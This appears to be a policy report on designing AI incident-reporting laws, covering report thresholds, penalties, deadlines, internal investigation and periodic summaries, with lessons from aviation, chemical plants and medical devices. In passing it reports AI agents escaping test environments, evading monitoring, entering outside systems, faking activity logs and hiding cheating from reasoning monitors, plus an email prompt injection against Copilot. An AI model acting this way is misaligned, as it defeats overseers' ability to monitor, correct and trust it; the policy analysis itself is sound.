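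A less obvious risk is that the government receiving the notice will want the capability for itself. Commerce's proposed rule listed dangerous capabilities among the things the government needed to know about, but it also aimed to make powerful models available to the defense industry and to help officials decide whether to "stimulate development" of them. Officials could therefore use a report that warns of a dangerous capability to acquire it.

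Moran's bill lets Commerce share reports with intelligence agencies. The bill limits the use of reports against the developer, but it doesn't stop an agency from using a report to decide which models to acquire. These agencies have a legitimate reason to see the reports, since they know a great deal about foreign hackers. But they also sometimes prefer to keep a dangerous tool secret, as the National Security Agency did with the Windows flaw behind WannaCry.

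If other countries learned of the finding, they might speed up their own programs, either to copy the capability or because they feared that a rival would use it first. Sharing findings among developers, as Kolt and colleagues propose, could push companies to speed up too, because each would learn what its competitors' models can do. In Astra's case, a confidential notice would have added little to this pressure, because OpenAI made the finding public the next day. A notice would add more pressure if the developer had not disclosed the finding publicly.

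Lawmakers can reduce this risk, but no reporting law will eliminate it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers disclose dangerous capabilities to only some of the participating government bodies, and that specialized agencies receive the reports in their own fields. A law could also let agencies use a notice only to protect people from the capability, and require a record of every official who reads it. Secrecy would make this restriction on use hard to enforce, since outsiders would rarely learn why an agency bought a particular model.

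## How thresholds set the number and quality of reports

A reporting rule for near misses, flaws or capabilities has to be workable for the number of cases that AI developers produce. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Models had tried to bypass guardrails, escape test environments and avoid monitoring. Some attempts failed, and most of the incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm. SB 53 would require reports of very few of these incidents, but a law that covered every near miss might require thousands of reports.

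### What a count of reports can show

There can be many incidents even when incidents are rare. Mills notes that AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small rate of misbehavior produces tens of thousands of cases. The table shows some published AI figures alongside the amount of activity behind them. Gomez and colleagues cite the two figures on users' wellbeing, which come from companies.

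| What happened | Out of how many | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts (about 500,000 a week) | Roughly 700 million weekly users, judging by the rate | 0.07% |
| Claude conversations had a severe potential to disempower the user (fewer than 1,500) | 1.5 million conversations | Below 0.1% |
| Claude models entered outside companies' systems (3 companies) | 141,006 test runs | 1 company per 47,000 runs |
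| Agents took unauthorized actions in a UK government test (10 runs) | 122 runs | 8% |

The UK test has one of the smallest counts and by far the highest rate. But its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. In another experiment, where escaping the test environment was the only way to complete the task, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

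The number of reports an agency receives is the product of four things:

Reports = amount of activity × reportable events per unit of activity × share of events reported × reports per event

Suppose companies run 1 million agent tasks a year, 1 task in 1,000 leads to a reportable event, and companies report half of these events once each (the numbers are invented). The agency gets 500 reports. If the number of tasks doubles and the rate of reportable events halves, it still gets 500. If companies improve their monitoring and report every event, it gets 1,000, although nothing has become more dangerous. Reports from Denmark's air traffic controllers jumped in this way when the law began to protect them from punishment.

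Duplicate reports can also inflate the count. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added useful information to another 7% that had already come from other sources. An agency that treated those additions as separate collisions would have counted some collisions twice.

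Comparing industries' annual totals of reports can't show which industry has the broadest reporting trigger. Aviation's total also depends on the number of flights, nuclear power's on the number of reactors, and banking's on the number of transactions. The number of reports per event differs too. European law can require several people to report the same aviation event, while a bank can put many related transactions in one report.

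### A broad trigger and a narrow one

Suppose AI developers record 100,000 unusual agent events in a year, and 100 are precursors of a serious accident. A broad reporting trigger covers 90% of the precursors and 5% of the other events, while a narrow one covers 40% of the precursors and 0.1% of the others. The agency has enough staff to read 500 reports, and it chooses them at random if it receives more. These numbers are invented, but a total of 100,000 events is plausible given the tens of thousands of incidents that companies are already investigating.

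| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors reported | 90 | 40 |
| Other events reported | 4,995 | About 100 |
| Share of reports that concern precursors | 1.8% | 29% |
| Precursors that staff read about | About 9 | 40 |

The broad trigger produces more than twice as many reports of precursors as the narrow one, but the staff end up reading about far fewer precursors. Precursors are rare, while there are 99,900 harmless events. Including just 5% of those adds about 5,000 reports, which make up nearly all the reports the staff receive.

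The agency would need enough staff to read about 2,260 reports to find about 40 precursors under the broad trigger, unless it sorted the reports first. Suppose a quick check picks out 80% of the precursors and 8% of the other reports. Staff could then read all the reports it picks out, 72 precursors and about 400 others, and the broad trigger would be clearly better. A weaker check that picked out half the precursors and a quarter of the others would leave about 1,300 reports, and staff reading 500 of those would find only about 17 precursors.

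Precursors also differ greatly in importance. If two of them accounted for most of the total risk, as at American nuclear plants, staff would most need to read about those two. If the narrow trigger had the same 40% chance of covering each precursor, staff would miss both about 36% of the time, compared with about 83% under the broad trigger without sorting. With a narrow trigger aimed at the most severe events, they should miss both less than 36% of the time, if people can recognize those events early.

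Unread reports have some value, although the calculation treats them as useless. After an accident, investigators can search old reports for similar cases, and a broad trigger gives them more to search. This is a reason to collect more reports than anyone can read if the purpose is learning, but a poor one if the purpose is emergency response, because a search after the accident is too late.

### When penalties produce too many reports

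Penalties can turn a narrow trigger into a broad one. When a company isn't sure whether it has to report an event, it can compare the cost of a report with the fine it risks by staying silent. If p is the probability that the event is reportable, F is the fine the company expects for leaving out a reportable event, and C is the cost of a report, then reporting is cheaper when

p × F > C, or p > C/F

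Suppose a report costs $2,000. If the expected fine is $100,000, the company reports any event that is at least 2% likely to be reportable. If the expected fine is $2 million, the maximum for one violation in Representative Moran's bill, that threshold falls to 0.1%, which is also the share of events that are precursors in the example above. If only precursors were reportable and the company couldn't tell them apart from other events, an expected fine above $2 million would lead it to report all 100,000 events. An agency that read 500 of these at random would find an average of 0.5 precursors.

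In Takáts's "crying wolf" model of reporting in general, high penalties for missed reports lead to so many reports that they stop being informative. The banking evidence supports this only partly. Few suspicious activity reports receive follow-up, as one would expect if banks file too many, but most federal investigators still use the reports, so they are clearly still informative. Neither finding isolates the effect of penalties, which would require comparing reports from before and after a penalty changed.

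AI developers may have the opposite problem, because a report can bring bad press, lawsuits and perhaps an order to suspend a product, as happened with Fable 5. A company that expects a report to cost it $10 million won't file one to avoid a $2 million fine, even if it knows the event is reportable. A high fine could therefore lead companies to file many trivial reports, which cost little, but still withhold the few that matter most.

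Lawmakers could respond by reserving large fines for failing to report events on a clear list, where the company can't honestly doubt that it has to report. For doubtful events, they could set small fines or none. They should also be careful about requiring companies to document every decision not to report. If the explanation takes as long as the report would have, the company might as well file the report. Unlike American banks, device makers have to document these decisions, which creates more paperwork but gives inspectors a record to check.

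### Severity, scale and novelty

California may soon have to make these choices. In September 2026, the governor asked state agencies how to extend SB 53's reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, a four-person expert panel recommended that the state expand reporting and shorten the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. The number of reports under an expanded law would depend on how they limited it.

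A threshold based on actual severity is the easiest to check, but it excludes most precursors. One based on potential severity includes them but requires more guesswork. Gomez and colleagues scored the exposure of a database on a platform for AI agents at 2 or 3 out of 5 for the harm it did, and at 4 or 5 for the harm it could have done if someone had exploited it. A law based on actual harm might not cover such a case. They classed it as an alert, meaning that other governments should be told about it but needn't coordinate a response.

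A severity scale can also miss harm that falls into several categories. Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on psychological harm to chatbot users and on a wave of sexual deepfakes that the Grok chatbot produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. On numerical scales, both cases scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4, the level labelled severe, even though regulators treated them as serious. Both were escalated after reviewers grouped related cases, so the outcome seems to have depended partly on the reviewers' judgment.

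A threshold based on **the number of people affected** is more exact. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technology failures in finance, the thresholds include effects on more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues see these thresholds as a workable middle ground between the AI Act's vague "serious harm" and SB 53's billion-dollar threshold.

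These numbers would need adjusting for AI. For a chatbot with 700 million weekly users, 100,000 people are about 0.014% of users, so even a very rare fault would reach the threshold. Ten percent would be 70 million people, so a fault could hurt many people before anyone had to report it. The number of users affected is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. If a model helps one person make a biological weapon, it has affected only one user at the time when a report would be most useful.

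A **novelty** threshold, which would exempt familiar problems from reporting, is risky because a repeat can be more worrying than the original. It may mean that a fix failed or that the behavior has spread to other models. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki because the takeover wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Since an agency learns less from the hundredth report of a problem than from the first, it would be better to let companies send a shorter report for a familiar problem than to exempt them from reporting it. They should still send a full one if the problem appears in a new model, continues after a supposed fix, or causes worse harm than before.

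**A closed list** of reportable events makes the number of reports easiest to predict and, as with aviation's collision-avoidance advisories, leaves little room to argue about whether an event must be reported. However, it misses events that nobody thought to list. The regulator can add such an event after it happens, which works for small failures but is too late for the first catastrophe of a new kind. A law could therefore combine a list with a general duty to report any event whose potential severity exceeds a high threshold, though that duty would be harder to enforce.

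### Deadlines for different tiers

A law can set several thresholds with different deadlines, as SB 53 does for imminent danger and the EU AI Act does for different kinds of harm.

OpenAI sorts cases by how much investigation they need. In September 2026 it published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing cases in which a model departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Investigators then consider what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes the three tracks that follow:

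| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, and perhaps notice to outsiders | None |

The most complex cases, including some in which the company may have to warn an outside party, therefore have no deadline. That is defensible for publication, because a company should understand a complicated incident before describing it publicly. But it would be a bad model for notifying a government or a victim, who may need to act before the facts are clear. A legal deadline should depend on how urgent the danger is, and complexity should delay only the final report.

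Shorter deadlines also produce more false alarms. In 15 days, a company can often find out that a suspicious connection was harmless and doesn't need to be reported. With a 48-hour deadline, it may have to report before it knows. Suppose a company has 40 doubtful events a year, and a two-week investigation would clear 30 of them. A 15-day deadline would produce 10 reports, while a 48-hour deadline could produce up to 40.

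Some unnecessary reports are acceptable if the 48-hour deadline covers only a small number of severe events. Thirty unnecessary notices a year don't take long to read, and two weeks is a long time for an escaped agent to be at large. SB 53 already lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, according to the text published by CounselStack. The state could also let companies withdraw reports, as American nuclear plants can. But if lawmakers applied the deadline to a much wider range of incidents, most of the reports the agency received might later turn out to be mistaken.

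The right tier for a report can also depend on who receives it. Gomez and colleagues escalated five of their ten test incidents for an international response, classed two as alerts and discarded three. One discarded case involved a failure to pass on a credible warning of danger. It may not have needed coordination between governments, but a national regulator would probably want to know about it.

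### One fault repeated millions of times

A fault in an AI model is present in every copy of it, so the same failure can occur in thousands of conversations at once, whereas a pilot's mistake normally affects one flight. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether to count repeated failures as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people or many separate products.

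The assistant in the earlier example makes a certain error 36,500 times a year. If the law counts every occurrence, this one fault produces seven times as many reports as the whole broad trigger does in the base-rate example. If the law counts causes, the fault produces one report, the same number as an error that happened only twice.

The EU's financial rules require firms to add up incidents with the same root cause, so incidents too small to report individually can become reportable together. SB 53 has no such provision, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". If an AI model caused $10 million in damage on each of 200 occasions, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no single incident exceeded $1 billion.

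Grouping requires someone to decide which incidents belong together. Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of shared cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. Two incidents might share faulty software, or might both depend on a model's ability to imitate voices. But a company often doesn't know the cause when it first has to report. The company could also put a severe incident into a group of trivial ones, where staff might overlook it.

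A workable rule might require a company to file one report for each suspected cause, giving the number of occurrences, the number of people affected and the worst outcome so far. The agency would rank the report by its worst outcome as well as its total. The company would have to update the report whenever the number of occurrences grew tenfold or the worst outcome became more serious. It would also have to split the report if an investigation found two causes. The assistant's error would then lead to one report and perhaps four updates in a year, instead of 36,500 reports.

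The same model often runs inside products made by several companies, and each company may report the same fault without knowing about the others. The agency would need the model's name and version in every report to link these reports. The duplicates would be useful because a developer may not see what its model does in another company's product.

Some harms occur continuously rather than as separate events. If hundreds of thousands of chatbot users show signs of mental distress every week, a trigger based on the presence of harm is always met, and companies would have to report constantly or not at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest requiring a report when the harm changes abnormally, much as financial firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and raise an alarm when the losses exceed a set tolerance.

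For example, if a harm normally occurs about 100 times a day at random, chance alone would push the daily count above 130 less than once a year. A count of 150 would be a strong sign that something had changed. But a company that recalculated its baseline every month might never notice a slow increase. At 6% a month, the harm would double in a year without any month looking unusual. This worry has some basis in practice, because Anthropic found that severe disempowerment potential in Claude conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The law would need both a fixed upper limit and a test for sudden changes, each applied to rates as well as counts, since a growing service will have more of every kind of harm.

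### Who sorts the reports, and how

Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in their Carnegie report on SB 53 that how California sorts information about AI incidents is one of the early design choices that will shape its management of AI risk for years. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. But if California broadens its reporting trigger to get that information without improving how it sorts reports, it could end up like the agency in the base-rate example, receiving more reports of precursors but reading fewer of them.

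SB 53 already sorts reports by who submits them. In the text on CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from frontier developers but only "may review" reports from the public. This makes sense if the office is overwhelmed, because developers usually know more about their own systems. But outsiders were the first to reveal several of the 2026 incidents, and members of the public have less reason to make an incident look minor. While the trigger remains so narrow that developers rarely have to report, the office may learn more from the public reports it isn't required to review.

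Companies also sort events before the government sees anything. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of software: fast filters check a model's inputs and outputs, slower ones examine whatever the fast filters flag, and others periodically review the logs. People then review the alerts. They can't keep up if the software is too sensitive, and they never see some events if it isn't sensitive enough.

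An agency could also use AI to sort reports, but the software's errors would be hard to detect. The check discussed earlier, which picked out 80% of the precursors, rejected about 4,600 reports, 18 of which concerned precursors. If staff read a random sample of the rejected reports to see what the software had missed, they would have to read about 256 on average to find one precursor. That would use half of their reading capacity for the year. A smaller sample would probably contain no precursors and could make the software look better than it was.

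Errors could also be concentrated in new kinds of failure, the ones a regulator most needs to notice. Software trained on past reports would probably sort these badly, even if it did well on familiar failures. If the agency and the companies used the same AI model for sorting, the agency's filter might miss the same events that a company's filter had missed.

A cheaper way to test the software is to plant reports whose importance the agency already knows. Staff could rewrite 50 past precursors with different names and details, mix them in with the real reports, and count how many the software picks out. The planted reports should include unusual cases, since rewritten versions of famous incidents would be too easy to detect. Inspectors could run the same test on a company's filters, using recorded agent activity instead of reports. This would reveal something about past incidents only if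 the company also kept the alerts it dismissed, so that inspectors could run them through better software.

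## Investigating near misses internally instead of reporting them

If an agency can't read thousands of reports a year, the law could let companies keep the reports instead of submitting them. It could require companies to investigate their own near misses, fix the problems they find and show the results to any inspector who asks. American chemical plants have worked under a rule like this since 1992.

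### The chemical-plant rule

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, wrote the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(m), for workplaces that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. An employer must investigate any incident that "resulted in, or could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release, which is a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that seriously endangers workers. The employer must:

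1. Start the investigation as promptly as possible, and no later than 48 hours after the incident.
2. Form a team that includes someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the incident involved the contractor's work.
3. Write a report that describes the incident, the factors that contributed to it and any recommendations.
4. Promptly resolve the findings and document the corrections.
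5. Review the report with the workers whose jobs it affects.
6. Keep the report for five years.

The employer doesn't have to send the report to anyone in government. If a stuck valve nearly causes a tank to overflow, OSHA will probably learn of it only if an inspector visits and asks for the file. Separate rules require companies to notify the government of deaths and other serious outcomes.

"Could reasonably have resulted in" is about as vague as the wording in device and product law, but a mistake matters less when a company has to investigate an event rather than report it. The company may still learn something about its plant by investigating a harmless event, whereas reporting it would mostly add to officials' workload.

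### EPA's rule and the missing definition

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a parallel rule since 1996 for accidents that endanger the public or the environment. The current text, in eCFR's *Incident investigation* (2026), has the same trigger and 48-hour limit and doesn't use the term "near miss".

An earlier version of EPA's rule included the words "i.e., was a near miss" after "could reasonably have resulted in a catastrophic release", according to a copy published by J. J. Keller, a compliance company. EPA added those words in 2017 and removed them in 2019. In 2022 it asked the public whether it should adopt a universal definition of "near miss". EPA (2024) decided not to, but left open the possibility of a later rule.

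Some commenters wanted a definition of "near miss" because, without one, inspectors could enforce the rule selectively and companies might not know in advance what they had to investigate. Others replied that the plants are too varied for one definition and that a near miss can be recognized only in context. GPA Midstream (2022), which represents natural gas processors, generally supported leaving the term undefined, and the American Chemistry Council (2024), another industry group, argued that a definition could cause confusion. Leaving the term undefined also gives companies more discretion, though the Council did support requiring them to look for root causes.

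EPA's 2024 rule requires a company to identify root causes only after accidents serious enough to go into a plant's official accident history. For those accidents, the company must use a recognized method and finish its report within 12 months. For a near miss, it only has to list contributing factors, and it has no deadline.

In February 2026, EPA proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule, but its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) keeps the requirement to analyze root causes, with a compliance date of May 10, 2027. The rollback was still a proposal in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

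There is little direct evidence that compulsory investigation prevents accidents. EPA acknowledged that it had no data showing that repeat accidents result from a failure to analyze root causes. It found that plants reporting one accident had often had several, but this could be due to poor investigation or to dangerous equipment.

### What BP knew before Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit used in making gasoline. For three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower without letting any out. At one point the tower held 158 feet of liquid while the control system showed about 8 feet. The liquid overflowed into a vessel called a blowdown drum, shot out of the stack above it and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded. The disaster killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

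The stack had no flare to burn off escaping vapor. The eight serious releases mentioned earlier all involved this drum and occurred between 1994 and 2004, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Two led to fires, and six produced vapor clouds that could have exploded if ignited. OSHA's rule was already in force, but BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, investigated only three of the eight.

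The Board's investigators examined 16 earlier startups of the tower since 2000, and in eight of them the pressure was at least double the normal level, according to EHS Today. BP investigated none of the abnormal startups as near misses, Reliable Plant reports.

BP had software that was supposed to tell managers when equipment ran outside its limits. But nobody had set an upper limit for the liquid in this tower, so the software never recorded a high level as a problem. BP also hadn't activated the feature that sent reports to managers. Refinery managers still told their superiors that the software was an important way to control risk.

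Two outside inquiries followed. A panel led by James Baker examined safety at BP's American refineries, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the root causes of the explosion. The Board says its investigators interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They blamed safety failures at every level of the company, including a culture in which some workers feared retaliation for reporting problems. The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP's leaders had "ignored the implications of previous incidents that were red warning flags", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

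Texas City is strong evidence that a duty to investigate can fail when nobody checks whether companies comply, but weaker evidence that reporting would have worked. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* recounts that OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but later dropped the citation. The Board criticized OSHA for focusing on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare disasters, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). Reports about the drum would have gone to an agency that already knew of the danger and hadn't forced a change.

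### Internal investigation and external reporting compared

| | Internal investigation | Report to an agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Candor** | Officials may never read the file, but they can ask for it | The company knows that officials will receive it |
| **Speed** | People who know the system can start at once | Officials can warn others early, but need time to understand the event |
| **Learning across companies** | Only if the company shares its findings | Possible, if the agency reads the report and passes on the lesson |
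| **Proof that the company met its duty** | A file, if an inspector knows to ask for it | A dated filing |
| **Cost** | High for the company | Lower for the company, but the agency needs staff |

Engineers may write more candidly when a regulator isn't the first reader, but this advantage of internal investigation is smaller than it seems. They still have to worry about their own managers, as workers at Texas City did, and a plaintiff's lawyer may later obtain the file.

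The main speed advantage of an internal investigation is that it can start sooner. Without a deadline for finishing, a company can leave a near-miss investigation open indefinitely. Even EPA's 12-month deadline for investigating serious accidents would be long for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model by then.

External reporting is better for learning across companies. In 2025, workers at Olin and PBF Energy opened the wrong equipment during maintenance. The Chemical Safety Board connected these accidents with one at a PEMEX refinery in Texas that had killed two people in 2024, according to Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports*. If the three companies had only investigated internally, each might have blamed a local mistake.

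Published lessons still help only if companies apply them. In 2022, a release of flammable liquid killed two workers at a BP-operated refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident with the one in Texas City.

Compliance is hard to prove because a missing file could mean that there was no near miss or that one happened and nobody investigated it. Short retention periods add to the difficulty. If inspectors visited a plant every ten years and the company kept reports for five, half of the reports would be gone before inspectors could ask for them.

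Investigating near misses internally can also cost more overall than reporting them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI developers have 5,000 near misses a year, that investigating one takes 40 hours, and that an official can read a report in two hours. The investigations would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time employees across the industry, while reading the reports would take 10,000 hours, or about five officials. Companies would get more for the money, though, since an investigation can find a cause that they can then fix.

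### Middle forms

A law can leave most of the investigating to the company and still give outsiders some view of it. The least burdensome way is to require a log that inspectors can read. The company would record each near miss upon discovery, in a numbered entry that it can't delete, and note whether it has investigated. An inspector could pick ten entries and ask for the files on them. The inspector could also compare the log with automatic records, such as an AI developer's list of blocked network connections, to find near misses that the company left out.

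A company could also send the government a short notice and then investigate internally. The notice might state only what happened, when, which model was involved and whether the danger continues. The company would send its findings later, as European airlines do. Officials would know from the start that the company should have a file on the event, and they could step in if the event looked serious.

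The third form is an external investigator, such as the Chemical Safety Board. The board can't fine companies, so they have somewhat less to fear from talking to it than from talking to a regulator. Chemical Processing's *CSB Issues New Incident Reports, Final Findings on PEMEX, Dow Chemical Releases* explains that the board learns of serious accidents through short compulsory notices and relies on them for its published summaries. But its Texas City investigation took nearly two years, so this form suits only a few events.

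The forms can work together. In the earlier example of an AI agent in a test environment, the developer might log the wrong network setting at stage (a) and investigate the blocked escape at stage (b). If the agent entered another company's system at stage (c), the developer might also have to give notice. If the agent destroyed data at stage (d), an outside investigator could take over.

### The records an investigation of an agent needs

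A refinery investigator can examine a broken valve, but the only evidence an AI agent leaves may be the data its developer saved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of record. The last column applies them to stage (b), when a monitor blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment.

| Record | Contents | What it might reveal at stage (b) |
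|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | Whether the agent planned to get out or followed an instruction it had read |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, recent changes and a way to run the model again | Whether the behavior began after an update |
| Tool information | What each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and any errors | Whether the developer gave the agent a tool it didn't need |

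The activity logs should cover both the model and the software around it. If a filter removed an error message before the agent could read it, investigators couldn't explain the resulting mistake from the agent's reasoning alone.

Public accounts often lack this information. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or it may have recognized what they were and obeyed anyway, and these failures could need different repairs. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, the public advisories lacked the details needed to tell which had happened.

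An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behavior. Investigators should therefore check the reasoning against what the agent did.

Developers can also run the same event again, which is impossible at a refinery. If an agent tries to escape in 30 of 1,000 repeats, they can estimate that it does so about 3% of the time under those conditions. This requires the exact model version, the settings and the original environment, so the test is much less reliable if the developer saved only the conversation.

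Ezell and colleagues suggest putting the less sensitive details in the incident report and keeping complete logs for investigators who ask. They recommend a standard retention period that developers can extend after an incident or when an agent does riskier work. At the time, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements that developers would store nothing by default.

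Keeping records for only 30 days can be too short to investigate a near miss. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its agent's false murder tip, and a developer that had deleted its records after 30 days would have had little left to investigate. But storing records longer exposes more private conversations. Participants in a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology raised this conflict, according to MeriTalk. The institute plans to study how logging should change but has set no deadline. The privacy objection is much weaker for internal tests, where many of the 2026 incidents happened, because those records usually contain no customer conversations.

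### What the reviews of the Hugging Face breach could establish

The outside reviews by METR and Redwood Research could establish how OpenAI's agents behaved, including that they had faked parts of their activity logs. An investigation that relied only on those logs might have missed this.

But the review's agreed limits excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and everything before late June. The reviewers therefore couldn't judge whether better safeguards should have stopped the agents or whether managers should have acted on the alerts. They also couldn't establish who at OpenAI had known in May that agents were reaching the internet, or why the warning went no further.

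EPA defines a root cause as an underlying reason for an incident that identifies a correctable failure in management systems and, where relevant, process design. By that definition, the voluntary investigations could not have found the root causes, because their scope excluded most of the places where such failures might be found. GovAI concludes that the investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope.

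OpenAI filled part of the gap by disclosing the May warning itself, which supports the case for internal investigation. But no outsider has publicly confirmed that its account is complete, and a company with more to hide could have omitted the warning.

A law that required outside investigations would therefore need to let the investigator decide which period and decisions to examine. If the Chemical Safety Board had looked only at the two and a half weeks before the Texas City explosion, it would have missed all eight earlier incidents at the blowdown drum.

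## Periodic summaries instead of single reports

A company that investigates its own near misses could still send the government totals every three months, in one document instead of hundreds of separate reports. Medical device makers in the United States and Europe already send summaries like these for problems that are common and fairly well understood.

### Three forms in medical device law

American medical device makers normally file a separate report for each malfunction that could seriously hurt someone if it recurred. Since 2018 the FDA has let makers of certain devices combine these reports into quarterly summaries, as FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* explains. Each summary covers one model and one type of problem. It gives the number of malfunctions, describes them, and explains what the company found and did. The summary for January through March is due April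 30.

FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) lists the cases that still need separate reports:

- any death or serious injury
- a malfunction that requires urgent action to protect public health, and later ones of the same kind until the company has dealt with the danger
- a malfunction that has led to certain kinds of recall
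- a type of malfunction that the company has never reported for that device
- anything the FDA asks to see separately

The FDA also generally excludes a new category of device from summary reporting for its first two years, so companies can summarize only familiar problems in fairly familiar products. If a company later learns that a malfunction it included in a summary seriously hurt someone, it must report that case separately within 30 days and subtract it from the summary's count.

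The European Union requires a broader document, the periodic safety update report, for all but the lowest-risk devices. In it, the manufacturer analyzes what it has learned since the device went on sale and considers whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The report must include sales figures, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. Manufacturers update it at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for medium-risk ones.

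EU trend reporting has no fixed schedule. A manufacturer must report a "statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of lesser incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks. It must write down beforehand how often it expects each problem, how it will test for an increase, and over what period, so that it can't wait for bad numbers and then choose a test that makes them look normal. But the law doesn't define how large an increase has to be, and eight years after the EU adopted the rule, *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), which explains it, was still a draft.

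### The summaries that doctors couldn't see

The FDA's current program replaced an older one, Alternative Summary Reporting, which kept millions of reports out of public view. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler described how the older program began. After scandals over device makers that underreported problems, new criminal penalties led companies to send thousands of reports a month to about 15 reviewers. Many were so alike that reading them was "mind-numbing", so the FDA began letting some companies send spreadsheets about well-known problems instead.

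Unlike today's summaries, these spreadsheets could include serious injuries. They didn't go into MAUDE, the public database that doctors and engineers search for device failures. After a surgical stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the private database. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the program.

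An FDA official mentioned the program in a 2004 journal article, and in 2016 a Minneapolis newspaper reported that the manufacturer Medtronic had used summaries for problems with a bone-growth product. But few people outside the agency knew the program's scale until March 2019, when KFF Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the private database since 2016.

The FDA announced in May that it would end the program. It had granted 108 exemptions since 1997 and revoked the last 13, according to device center director Shuren's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. In June it released the old records, which the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files* puts at more than 6 million events from 1999 to April 2019. Breast implants alone accounted for over 350,000 apparent injuries, according to ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast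 Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports*.

According to RAPS's *FDA releases 20 years of data*, the agency attributed the secrecy to companies sending the reports in a format that didn't fit the public database. That is a poor reason for two decades of secrecy, because a regulator can receive summaries and still publish the totals, as the FDA does now. Publication seems to have mattered, because the FDA had been receiving the numbers for years but began reviewing stapler safety soon after the KFF story.

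Medtronic's public reports of problems with surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended. As with Denmark's air traffic controllers, the jump probably reflected a change in reporting more than in safety.

### A trend trigger with numbers

Suppose an AI agent carries out 1 million tasks a quarter, and its developer's monitors block an average of 20 attempts to go beyond its limits (these numbers are invented). If the attempts occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing N or more in a quarter is

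P(N or more) = 1 − the sum, for k from 0 to N − 1, of e^(−20) × 20^k / k!

The chance of a count of 31 or more is 1.3%, and the chance of 32 or more is 0.8%. If the law set the limit at 1%, the developer would have to report a count of 32 or more. Chance alone would produce such a count about once every 30 years. An agency that watched 50 counts of this kind would receive one or two false alarms a year, which is tolerable.

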